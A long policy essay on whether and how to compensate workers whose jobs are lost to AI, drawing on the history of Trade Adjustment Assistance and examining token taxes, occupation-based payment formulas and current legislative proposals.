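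Both the size of the decline and the occupations behind it depend on the data. Customer service contributes to the decline in both the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues and the study of successive AI capabilities by Dominski and colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also count software development among the occupations where young workers' employment has fallen substantially, while Dominski and colleagues find that technical occupations contribute little to the decline, even though AI's abilities advanced most there. Programmers have the highest observed exposure and account for the most use in Claude's logs, so the two studies disagree about job losses in the occupation with the most recorded AI use.

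## Can anyone show that a particular job was lost to AI?

Studies of occupations can at best show that a group has fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. Compensating one paralegal requires a finding about why that paralegal lost their job. The US government has long experience of making such findings for imports through its Trade Adjustment Assistance programme (TAA), which from 1962 to 2022 took new claims for income support and training from workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition.

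### Sixty years of paying by cause

President Kennedy proposed the programme as part of his case for lower tariffs, arguing that people hurt by imports should not bear the whole cost. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces what followed.

Under the 1962 law, workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Those who succeeded could receive up to 75% of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, and 26 more weeks of support if they trained. Officials approved none of the 26 petitions filed before November 1969. Leibenluft blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the tariff commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the White House.

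Congress rewrote the test in 1974. Imports now had to be an important cause of the loss but not necessarily the largest, and workers no longer had to trace the imports to a trade agreement. Officials had 60 days to decide. Between 1975 and 1981 they certified 1.3 million workers.

| Period | Share of petitions approved |
|---|---|
| 1962 to October 1969 | 0 of 26 |
| Late 1970s | 65% |
| 1980 | 81% |
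| 1981 and 1982 | under 15% |

The Reagan administration wanted to end the programme and was stricter about claims. The mix of petitions may also have changed after a surge in 1980, but import competition can hardly have changed enough in a year to explain a fall from 81% to under 15%. Applications dropped too, and one expert thought many workers believed the programme no longer existed.

In later decades, investigators at the Labor Department looked for any one of three things, which Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes:

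- The employer's sales fell because of competing imports.
- The employer moved production abroad.
- The employer supplied, or bought from, a firm that met one of the first two tests (from 2002).

Three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state career centre could file a TAA petition. The investigator could subpoena the firm's confidential records and usually decided within about 60 days. Approval covered everyone the plant laid off from a year before the petition to two years after the decision, including workers who hadn't filed. The investigator decided whether imports had hurt the plant and, if they had, treated every layoff there as a result, without examining why a particular machinist lost a job.

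Even with this shortcut, the programme missed most of the people it was meant to help. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Five years at that rate would have covered only 650,000 people, including some who had lost their jobs to imports from other countries. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Many who did qualify never used the programme. An evaluation that Hyman cites found that 25 to 45% of those offered benefits took them up.

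Congress let TAA lapse in 2022, and it now serves only workers whose petitions had already succeeded.

### Two investigators, two answers

Hyman measured the programme's effect on workers by using the fact that some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Comparing approved workers with rejected ones would mislead, because the two groups came from different industries and had different prospects. But supervisors assigned cases mainly to whichever investigators had capacity, so the assignment was close to random once Hyman accounted for industry and investigators' specialisms.

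He scored each investigator's leniency on all their cases except the one in question:

L = (A − a) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of cases the investigator handled, A is the number they approved, and a is 1 if they approved this case and 0 if not. An investigator who approved 15 of 23 petitions has a leniency score of 14/22, or 64%, for a petition they approved and 15/22, or 68%, for one they rejected. Leaving out the current case keeps its outcome from affecting the score.

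Hyman then matched petitions to earnings records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Workers whose investigator was 10 percentage points more lenient were 6 points more likely to get approval. Their pay, age and employment before the layoff did not differ in any way that mattered, which supports the claim that assignment was close to random. Any later gap in earnings should therefore come from the extra approvals, and dividing one by the other gives the effect of approval:

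effect of approval = difference in earnings / difference in approval rate

If workers with the more lenient investigator later earned $3,000 more on average, for example, the effect would be 3,000 / 0.06 = $50,000. Hyman found that approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 while they trained, but ten years later had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar rejected workers. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year.

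In 2012, the research firm Mathematica had reached a much more negative result. It compared participants with other unemployed people and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed them for only four years, which included the Great Recession, and the two groups may have differed in ways it could not observe. Hyman's method accounts better for such differences, and his longer study period can capture gains that arrive after training. His estimate of the programme's annual rate of return is still modest, between 0 and 9.1%.

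This research was possible because investigators reached different decisions on similar petitions, which is a problem for causal attribution. They disagreed even though they had subpoena power, a legal definition of cause and decades of precedent. This doesn't make the findings arbitrary, since many cases were probably clear and only borderline ones would depend on the investigator. The disagreement also doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient investigators were right. If a third party could have established that, the Labor Department would presumably have used the same method to decide the cases.

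Approval rates were also 22 percentage points higher for petitions filed by companies than for those from state career centres. Companies may have filed only strong cases, or their cooperation may have made the evidence easier to get. If cooperation made the difference, workers claiming that AI took their jobs would depend even more on their employer, because few outsiders know which tasks a firm has handed to software.

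### What a petition about AI would have to prove

An import investigator could look for a fall in the firm's sales, but a firm can cut jobs because of AI while its sales are rising. The closest parallel is the second test, which covers moving production abroad, because there too the employer decides to have the work done another way. Investigators with a subpoena might find out when an automated agent began summarising contracts and how much the managers expected to save. They would probably also find other reasons for the layoffs.

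Suppose a law firm has 20 paralegals. It loses a client who supplied a quarter of their work and installs an AI agent that cuts the time needed for the remaining work by a fifth. The firm now needs 20 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 12 paralegals, so eight lose their jobs. How many of those eight jobs were lost to AI?

| Which change comes first | Jobs lost to the client's departure | Jobs lost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
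| The client leaves | 5 | 3 |
| The firm installs the agent | 4 | 4 |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. Without the agent, the firm would have needed 15 paralegals, so three of the eight losses would not have happened. If the client had stayed, the agent alone would have eliminated four jobs. Under the 1962 test, nobody would qualify, because the agent doesn't account for more than half of the losses in either row. Under the 1974 test, all eight would probably qualify, including the five who would have lost their jobs even without the agent. A fund could pay each of them part of the benefit, but it would have to choose between three eighths and a half.

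These figures also depend on an agreed estimate of how much time the agent saves. In a real case the firm would supply that estimate, and the paralegals who could dispute it would no longer work there.

### What employers report

Asking employers why they laid people off would be cheaper than investigating, and New York tried it first. State law requires firms with at least 50 employees to give 90 days' notice of a layoff that affects a third of the workforce or 250 people at one site, according to Andrew Dunn, then a student at Harvard Law School. Since March 2025 the notice form has had a checkbox for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and those who tick it must name the technology.

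National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. They cited reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation. AI may have played no part in any of these layoffs. But employers may not know whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, or whether a partial cause is enough, because the state added the question to the form without changing the law behind it. The thresholds also exclude small layoffs. If the law firm with 20 paralegals had 100 staff in all, it could lay off eight without filing a notice.

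National layoff counts give a very different impression. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tallies the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 142,393 of these, or 21%, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the figures by the Chinese financial site 中财网.

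The monthly figures are erratic. Employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November, 28% of the total and more than sixteen times as many as in October. A few large announcements probably account for the jump, since AI's ability to replace workers can't have grown that much in a month. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, and consumer products led all industries that month with 16,807 cuts. The figures count all the cuts in such a plan on the day the company announces it, though many of the jobs still exist and some may never be cut.

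The tally records the reasons employers give and doesn't test them, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. In the same article, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, writes that the labour data don't show AI replacing workers in large numbers.

Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI may worry investors less than blaming weak sales. Some firms also lay people off because they expect AI to matter later, before it does the work, according to a Harvard Business Review investigation summarised in AI Agent Store's *This Weekly Update* (2026). Such forecasts are often wrong. In McKinsey's survey about a year earlier, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% now report that it did, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before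 It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

A worker laid off because an employer overestimated AI has, in one sense, lost a job because of AI, though no software took over the work. It is hard to say whether a compensation fund should pay, and the answer could change after it has paid. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Forrester, which reports that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI and expects them to quietly reverse half of those layoffs by hiring workers abroad or at lower pay. If a law firm lays off eight paralegals to use an AI agent that fails, then hires eight in another country, an investigator would attribute the layoffs to AI in the first month and to offshoring a year later.

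Understating AI's role in layoffs protects a company's reputation. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) quotes the firm's chief executive on the "real reputational risk" of blaming a layoff on automation. Admitting AI's role could soon cost money as well. One New York bill would give workers a 90-day transition period, with continued pay or retraining, when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of large cuts in jobs or hours. It would also fine wilful violators up to $10,000 a day. If the bill passed, an employer that had told investors AI was behind earlier cuts would have good reason to call the next ones restructuring.

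Legislators want more disclosure. A January bill in the New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would add the AI question to the layoff-notice law, which would at least settle whether employers must answer it. Another state bill would require companies with more than 100 employees or publicly traded shares to report annually on how AI affects hiring, job cuts and unfilled positions. In Congress, Dunn notes, several bills would collect data on job losses from AI, and before TAA expired Senator Peters proposed extending it to automation. Clearer questions would remove some of the confusion, but the answers would still come from employers, who have the most to gain or lose from them. An auditor could check the answers against a firm's records but would face the same problem as the investigator with the eight paralegals.

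### Nobody to file the claim

Most of AI's effect on jobs may come through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. For *Working with AI* (not Microsoft's Copilot study of the same title), Anthropic economists Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. They heard of few layoffs but a good deal of reduced hiring.

*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the tools. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many companies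 also cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones.

The economists chose the companies for variety, and all of them are customers of the firm that did the interviewing, so the proportions don't represent the whole economy. Managers may also find it easier to tell an interviewer about a job they never filled than about a person they dismissed. But young workers' payroll records also pointed to reduced hiring. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

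Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, even though it produces more code per person and closes more sales per salesperson than before. This can reduce openings for beginners even if nobody leaves.

One company in the interviews cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it started using an AI agent to check documents against the company's approval rules. Suppose it had planned to hire 50 reviewers from 600 applicants and hired four instead. Forty-six people lost a job they would have had, but nobody can identify them. Each applicant's chance of being hired fell from 8.3% to 0.7%. If the job was worth $20,000 more to an applicant than the next best option, the average loss was about $1,500. The total loss across all 600 applicants was $920,000, the same as $20,000 for each of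 the 46.

None of the 600 could have filed a petition under TAA, which required a separation from an employer. They have no layoff date, no former wage to base a benefit on, and perhaps no occupation, if this would have been their first job. Most wouldn't know that anything had happened, because companies don't advertise posts they decide not to create. The New York bill on annual reports would make employers count unfilled positions. This could greatly improve the statistics, but it wouldn't identify the people affected.

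When a company leaves a post empty after a resignation, the loss falls on the unknown person it would have hired next. The person who resigned chose to go and may have a better job. Contractors have a stronger claim, because they can be identified and can show that their work stopped. But a client doesn't have to give a reason for not renewing a contract, and a US fund would probably not pay offshore contractors.

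Investigators could improve on TAA's record with layoffs by asking better questions or using a looser test, but neither would help with hiring. If the interviews are even roughly typical, a programme that pays for proven job losses would miss most of the work lost to AI so far.

### Should the reason matter?

Supporters of basing aid on why a job was lost argue that some job losses do more harm than others. Leibenluft says adjustment programmes address losses that are significant, concentrated and persistent, meaning that people lose a position they had already attained, many lose it together, and the old job doesn't come back. Job losses from trade seem to have hurt workers and places more than other job losses did, partly because they were so concentrated. A paralegal laid off because her firm lost a client can apply to the firm that won it. If AI has cut the need for paralegals everywhere,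 she no longer has that option, and retraining or a top-up to the wages of a lower-paid job makes more sense than a few months of unemployment benefit.

They also argue from political consent. A country may gain overall from trade or technology, but voters who fear the losses can block it, and a promise to compensate the losers helps to win them over. Leibenluft cites three studies of whether TAA worked this way:

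- Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election voters punished the governing party more for job losses to foreign competition than for other job losses, and more strongly where officials had denied aid to a larger share of workers.
- Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc, using 25 years of data, found fewer requests for tariff protection from counties whose TAA petitions had tended to succeed. Rejected petitions had no such effect.
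- Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You linked higher approval rates to a modestly lower vote for Donald Trump in 2016.

These results come from comparing places, so other differences between those places may explain part of them, though Margalit checked that officials were not simply denying more claims in Democratic areas. Approval of claims seems to be what calmed voters. A programme that has to establish cause will reject many people who believe they qualify, and Margalit's result suggests that rejection could leave them angrier than having no programme would.

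The main objection to targeted aid is that it is hard to sort workers by why they lost their jobs. Leibenluft thinks that the effort to avoid helping the "wrong" people kept aid from workers whom trade had plainly hurt, or delayed it until it was of little use. AI would make the sorting harder, because it is likely to change work in most industries at once. If a lawyer displaced by AI got generous support while a cook whose restaurant closed got ordinary unemployment benefit, the programme would also favour the better paid for no reason the cook could accept. A weak programme can also give politicians an excuse to avoid better policies. Leibenluft argues that they used the existence of TAA, which unions called "burial insurance", to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses.

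Hyman's results add to the case against screening by cause. His estimate covers workers whose approval depended on the investigator, so the role of imports in their layoffs was open to dispute. They still gained about $50,000, so the training evidently helped even when the cause of the layoff was uncertain. In a later study, Hyman and two colleagues examined TAA's wage insurance, which paid older workers part of the difference if their new job paid less. They compared workers just above and just below the qualifying age of 50, and found that the insurance raised earnings by $18,000 over four years and paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending. Wage insurance could also be paid without establishing the cause of a layoff, because the payment can be calculated from the old and new wages. These findings come from people who had lost jobs at firms with a plausible trade claim,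 so the gains for other laid-off workers might be smaller.

President Nixon proposed dropping the distinction in 1973 by replacing TAA with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft favours a version of this for AI, with much better support for all displaced workers and extra help for those whose skills have lost their value. Dunn would keep a separate programme, "AI Adjustment Assistance", but suggests that states could enrol workers automatically when they receive a mass-layoff notice, which would avoid the petition and the wait. Automatic enrolment would also bring in people who lost their jobs for other reasons. It would leave out the eight paralegals, whose layoff was too small to need a notice, and everyone who was not hired because of the document-checking agent.

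## What would payments be tied to, and who would get them?

A fund could pay whole occupations according to how much AI use the logs assign to them, without determining why each person lost a job. None of the plans now under discussion works this way. The rule is still worth examining because it is the most direct way to turn usage figures into money, and calculating the payments shows who would gain most.

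### A fund that follows the conversations

The fund would first give each occupation a share of the money equal to its share of an AI service's conversations. It would then divide that money equally among the people who work in the occupation. If the fund has F dollars for N workers nationwide, occupation *k* gets F × f<sub>p</sub>(k) dollars and has N × f(k) workers. Each of them receives

payment<sub>k</sub> = (F × f<sub>p</sub>(k)) / (N × f(k)) = (F / N) × ψ<sub>k,p</sub>

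A worker's payment is the average payment, F / N, times the representation ratio, ψ. That ratio is the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of jobs.

A $10 billion fund shared among 154 million workers, roughly the number of wage and salary jobs in the US, would pay an average of about $65. Suppose the fund were divided among occupations by their share of conversations in the February 2026 Claude.ai data that Yin and Ogut tabulate. Computing occupations have 32.3% of conversations and 3.4% of jobs, a ratio of 9.5, so they would get $3.23 billion for about 5.2 million people, or $617 each. Food preparation has 0.7% of conversations and 8.8% of jobs, a ratio of 0.08, so it would get $70 million for about 13.6 million people, or $5.17 each.

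The table gives the payment per worker for these and other groups, first with the Claude.ai shares and then with those from Claude's API.

| Major group | Claude.ai data | Claude API data |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | $617 | $987 |
| Arts, design and media | $482 | $241 |
| Education and library | $151 | $35 |
| Office and administrative | $52 | $97 |
| Legal | $49 | $16 |
| Food preparation | $5.17 | $0.74 |
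| Transportation | $1.46 | $1.46 |

With the Claude.ai data, a computing worker would receive about 119 times as much as a food preparation worker. Yin and Ogut write that the ratio varies by a factor of 72 across the 22 major groups, but the shares in their table give a wider range. Computing's ratio is more than 400 times transportation's, though that figure is rough because the smallest shares are rounded.

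Switching from chat to API data would nearly double the payment to office workers and cut the payment to teachers by more than three quarters, although neither group's work would have changed. In a sample of a million conversations, each conversation's code would direct $10,000 of the fund. If the classifier coded ten conversations about paralegals' contracts as editing, $100,000 would go to other occupations.

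### Who gains and who drops out

The same formula has a second form. Let C be the total number of conversations, C<sub>k</sub> the number that the classifier assigns to occupation *k*, and N<sub>k</sub> the number of people working in it:

payment<sub>k</sub> = (F / C) × (C<sub>k</sub> / N<sub>k</sub>)

The first factor is the same for every occupation, and the second is the number of conversations per worker, so the fund would in effect pay a fixed price for each conversation. The occupations whose work people bring to the chatbot most often would get the most. Many of the people who use it for that work may be better off because of AI. The formula would not count the effect of an automated till on a cashier, because the till generates no chatbot conversations.

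The rule does even worse for people who have already lost their jobs. In the earlier example, firms lay off 40 of their 100 paralegals. Before the layoffs, each paralegal receives $49, or $4,900 in total. If the remaining 60 take over all the conversations, the group still gets about $4,900, so each of the 60 receives $82 and the 40 receive nothing. If the work goes to a vendor's system instead and the 60 stop using the chatbot, nobody receives anything.

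A fund could reduce this problem by dividing the money among everyone who held the job in some earlier year. In the first case, the 40 would get $49 each, the same as the 60 still at work. In the second, they would still get nothing, because the occupation has no conversations left. Yin and Ogut warn more generally that an occupation may rarely appear in the logs because its workers have little access to AI, because few have adopted it, or because AI has already displaced them.

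### The retraining-fund simulation

Yin and Ogut compared dividing their hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund by occupations' shares of Claude.ai conversations with dividing it by their shares of employment. The usage rule would send $3.87 billion to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have a degree. The employment rule would send that money to middle-wage occupations instead, mainly in sales, office support, transportation, production and food preparation.

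The paper's introduction describes the employment rule as a ranking of exposed occupations. In the simulation appendix, however, the rule uses only employment, so it pays every worker the same $65, whether AI can do all of the job or none of it. The simulation shows how far usage shares depart from an equal split, but it can't show that an equal split would reach the people AI threatens. Yin and Ogut call the exercise illustrative and add that a policy for the workers AI affects most might need other weights.

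The $3.87 billion also looks more like a total than a difference between the rules. Based on the paper's own shares, computing and business occupations together would get $3.71 billion under the usage rule and $1.01 billion under the employment rule. The difference is $2.70 billion, which is still a large sum to move towards people who earn more than most.

### Where the money would come from

Most current plans would raise money from AI regardless of which occupation used it, usually through a token tax, which is charged on the text AI models process or on what customers pay for it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a percentage to the provider's token charges. At 10%, a company that bills $1 million for tokens would owe $100,000. The paper also proposes separate rates for different families of models, because tokens aren't a standard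 unit. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the model and the language.

They would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, so a law firm that buys an agent to do its paralegals' work would presumably pay no tax on it. That is hard to reconcile with another aim of taxing automated work, removing the tax advantage that software has over employees.

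The most developed token tax proposal in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 6 August with two other Democrats. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that large AI companies would owe either a percentage of the value of their tokens, starting at 2%, or a percentage of their revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates, starting at 3%, whichever is higher. The two methods can give different results for subscriptions. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost $100 at list price. The tax on revenue would be 60 cents. If the law valued tokens at list price, the tax on tokens would be $2, and the company would owe that instead.

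At the starting rate, each $100 billion of taxable AI revenue would raise $3 billion. That is $19 for every US worker, or a year's wages for 60,000 people earning $50,000.

In The American Prospect, a political magazine, Casar argues that such a tax is feasible because AI companies already track usage to bill their customers. That is a good argument that the tax could be collected, but it doesn't help link usage to occupations, since an invoice for a million tokens doesn't record whether they were used for contracts or recipes.

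A company that runs an open-weight model itself pays no seller for its use. According to Casar's office (2026), in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, such a company would owe the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would then have to decide whether the company had cut staff because of AI. The same question arises for the law firm that lost a client and installed an agent in the same year, but here the answer would determine a tax bill rather than a benefit.

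Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed a different kind of token tax in May 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reports that technology companies would pay "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed". If a unit is a token, the fraction would have to be very small. For a model that costs $10 per million tokens, a tax of a tenth of a cent per token would add $1,000 per million, a hundred times the price. A 2% tax on the same tokens would add 20 cents. A flat charge would also become a larger share of the price as models get cheaper.

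In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10% surcharge on token charges, about the rate he says employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a fund outside the normal budget, reserved by law for displaced workers. He would start collecting it now and set the payment rules later, because nobody yet knows which industries AI will hit hardest or when.

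Waiting could produce a better payment rule, but only if someone keeps the evidence that rule would need. People who lose their jobs now would also have to wait until Congress agreed on how to pay them.

The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would raise money by ending bonus depreciation for AI data centres rather than by taxing AI use. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable income in the first year, instead of over several years. Each year the Treasury would calculate the extra revenue from this change and transfer that amount to the fund.

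Because the change mainly affects when companies pay, the extra revenue depends on how fast they are building. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers every year, pays tax at 21%, and must spread each deduction evenly over five years. Losing the bonus raises its tax by $16.8 million in the first year. In the second year it can also deduct part of the first year's purchase, so the extra tax falls to $12.6 million, and by the fifth year it is zero. The fund would have a steady income only if spending on data centres kept growing, and a slump in construction could drain it just as layoffs rose. The bill would also stop the transfers after five years.

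### What would release the money

Casar's bill would tie its tax rates to unemployment. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the lowest rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%, and that rates rise as U-4 does. U-4 is the ordinary unemployment rate plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, non-profits, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. People who lost their jobs could get one of these new ones, but they would not be compensated for the loss itself.

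In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) also uses unemployment as the main trigger, in three tiers. At about 5%, it recommends preparation, including wage insurance and investment accounts that give people a stake in economic growth. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and support workers in the worst-hit industries. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, it would look for new taxes and ways to share the proceeds. The candidates it names are levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue, and universal basic income, but it says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. Anthropic would have to pay such levies, so it has an interest in how severe conditions must get before they apply.

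A draft by Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has a similar trigger. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that the draft would start a federal response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters.

An unemployment trigger is hard to dispute and needs no new data, but a banking crisis could set it off and raise Casar's tax on AI companies even if AI had displaced no workers. The trigger can also miss weaker hiring of young people, because the national unemployment rate can stay near 5% while entry-level hiring of paralegals nearly stops. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem and advises governments to also watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation.

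Warner's bill comes closest to dealing with it. To get priority, a person must be losing work or facing its loss, need help finding a stable job, and belong to at least one of six groups. These include people on unemployment benefits, people whose hours or earnings have fallen materially, recent graduates facing weak hiring, and workers in occupations, industries or regions that the Secretary of Labor identifies as exposed to AI or other technological change. The Secretary would identify the groups from indicators such as unemployment claims, wage records, entry-level hiring trends, employer reports and exposure to AI. Workers would not have to show that AI was the sole or main cause.

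This drops the test that made Trade Adjustment Assistance so slow and uneven, and it can cover people whom no employer ever hired. The exposure list would affect who gets priority within a local area but not how much money the area gets, because the bill divides its funds for individual training accounts among areas in the same proportions as an existing federal training programme. The main benefits are training, help with costs such as child care and housing during it, and grants to employers that keep or retrain staff. Recipients wouldn't be paid for their losses. One part of the bill makes students pay a third of the cost of a course, and another third if they don't finish.

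Steyer's plan depends most on why someone lost their job. He promised jobs in health care, housing and energy to people displaced by AI, so someone would have to decide which job losses AI caused. A paralegal whose firm blamed layoffs on a lost client might have no claim, while another whose firm mentioned AI in its layoff announcement might have a good one.

An equal dividend doesn't require deciding who qualifies, because everyone does. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* takes a related approach, public ownership. Osmonbekov describes a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans part of those companies through shares. People could share in the gains without an occupation code, whether through equal payments or public spending.

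| Plan | Source of money | What decides who benefits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tokens or AI revenue, at rates that rise with unemployment | Grants for new jobs | Introduced in the House; referred to two committees |
| National Workforce Transition Fund Act | End of a tax break for AI data centres | Loss of work plus labour-market indicators | Introduced in the Senate as S. 5055 |
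| Anthropic's framework | Undecided | Mainly unemployment; exposed occupations get early access to accounts | Company policy paper |
| Steyer's plan | Flat tax on data processed | Job loss due to AI | Campaign proposal, May 2026 |
| Weinberg's plan | 10% surcharge on token charges | Left for later | Founder's proposal, no bill |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | One-time 50% tax on three AI companies | Public ownership | Senate proposal |

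None of these plans is law. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Steyer's plan could not yet have taken effect, because California's next governor doesn't take office until January 2027. The number and status of Warner's bill come from PolicyRisk's page on it.

### Which plans need usage by occupation

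None of the six proposals needs a company to classify conversations by occupation. Casar's bill needs a count of tokens, a revenue figure and an unemployment rate. An equal dividend needs a list of residents. Steyer's jobs guarantee needs causal attribution, which usage data can't supply. Weinberg's fund might need either kind of attribution, depending on the rules Congress writes.

Two plans could use data on AI use by occupation. The Secretary of Labor could consult it when deciding which occupations count as exposed under Warner's bill, but could equally use capability ratings or hiring trends. The investment accounts Anthropic proposes would open first to children, young adults entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to displacement by AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. Identifying those occupations would require a ranked list, which Anthropic's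 Economic Index could help produce, though the company concedes that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story".

Mistakes in the list would also do less harm with accounts than with a one-off payment. If the list wrongly left out paralegals, they would get their accounts later. With $1,000 in each account and a return of 5% a year, someone who joined five years late would have $2,079 twenty years after the accounts began, about 22% less than the $2,653 held by someone who joined at the start. Under a one-off payment, the same mistake would mean they got nothing.

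### The best case for targeting occupations

Equal payments avoid every problem of classification, but they are small. A $10 billion fund split among about 340 million US residents would give each person about $29. The same fund could give $20,000 to each of 500,000 people. Even if half of them had lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, the other 250,000 would be far better off than with $29. Anthropic similarly describes payments that follow displacement as more precise than broad ones but harder to administer.

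An occupation code could supply some of that precision without anyone investigating layoffs. Suppose there are ten occupations with 100,000 workers each. In every occupation, 3,000 people a year lose their jobs for ordinary reasons, and in one of them another 2,000 lose theirs because of AI.

| Who gets $20,000 | Recipients | Displaced by AI | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who lost a job | 32,000 | 2,000 (6%) | $640 million |
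| Those who lost a job in the affected occupation | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | $100 million |

The second programme reaches the same 2,000 people for less than a sixth of the cost, without having to identify them among the 5,000. Including the other 3,000 isn't obviously a mistake, because a paralegal who lost her job when a client left is now looking for work in the same shrinking occupation and may need to retrain too. A fund could also reach people who never got a first job by including recent graduates of paralegal courses.

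The result depends on choosing the right occupation. If the fund picked one of the other nine, it would spend $60 million on 3,000 people who had lost their jobs for ordinary reasons, and the 2,000 would get nothing. Exposure indices often disagree about single occupations, so a fund would do better to require several signs at once, such as high exposure, falling entry-level hiring and rising unemployment claims from the same occupation.

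Usage data could be one of these signs, but the volume of conversations is a poor choice. In the payroll study of young workers, weaker employment growth was associated with automated use of Claude, but not significantly with overall use. If a fund used the logs, it would therefore do better to track how people use AI for an occupation's tasks than how much they use it, provided that the definition of automation stayed the same across data releases.

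Finally, the fund must be able to confirm that a claimant was a paralegal. Warner's bill would pay states to add job titles, hours worked and job locations to the wage records they collect. Employers would presumably report the titles, and if payments depended on them, both employers and workers would have a reason to care which title was reported.

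## How would people respond once a code decides a payment?

If a fund paid by occupation, job titles would be only one of the inputs that affected payments. Under the conversation-based formula, a worker's payment rises with the number of chats assigned to the occupation and falls with the number of people in it. Hardly anyone now gains by changing either number, so errors in them are mostly accidental. Payments would give five groups a reason to change these numbers.

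| Who | What they control | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The classifier, the sample and the reported totals | Send doubtful chats to one occupation instead of another, leave out a product, report fewer tokens |
| Employers | Job titles and the accounts that staff use | Rename posts, move work from chat to an API or back |
| Professional bodies | Requests for new occupation codes | Ask for a narrow code that covers the heaviest users |
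| Workers | The occupation they claim | Pick the best-paid code that plausibly fits |
| Users | The wording and number of chats | Mention a job in the request, send automated chats |

An AI company that owes a token tax saves money by reporting fewer tokens, and Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to do it. There is more than one valid way to split a text into tokens, so a company could report the split with the lowest count. It could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one the customer chose, or leave out reasoning tokens, the text a model produces before its answer, which outsiders can't see. The company has less at stake in the occupation codes, because it owes the same tax whichever occupation gets the money. But a company that sells to law firms might not want its own figures to put paralegals at the top of a list of automated jobs. It could prevent that by rewording the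 classifier's prompt, without falsifying any numbers.

Employers could change the figures without meaning to. If a law firm moved its paralegals from consumer chat to a program built on an API, their recorded usage could drop to zero or multiply, depending on which traffic the fund counted.

A professional body has to argue for a new code on statistical grounds, but it can choose which code to ask for. Suppose a quarter of 400,000 paralegals account for three quarters of the occupation's chats. If those 100,000 people had their own code, they would each get three times as much as before, and the other 300,000 would each get a third as much. O\*NET revisions already matter to employers who sponsor visas. The Labor Department recently moved computer systems analysts to Job Zone 4, a rating for jobs that need considerable preparation. In *DOL Raises the Bar for Computer Systems Analysts*, the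 law firm Greenberg Traurig advised employers to update the letters that support their visa petitions.

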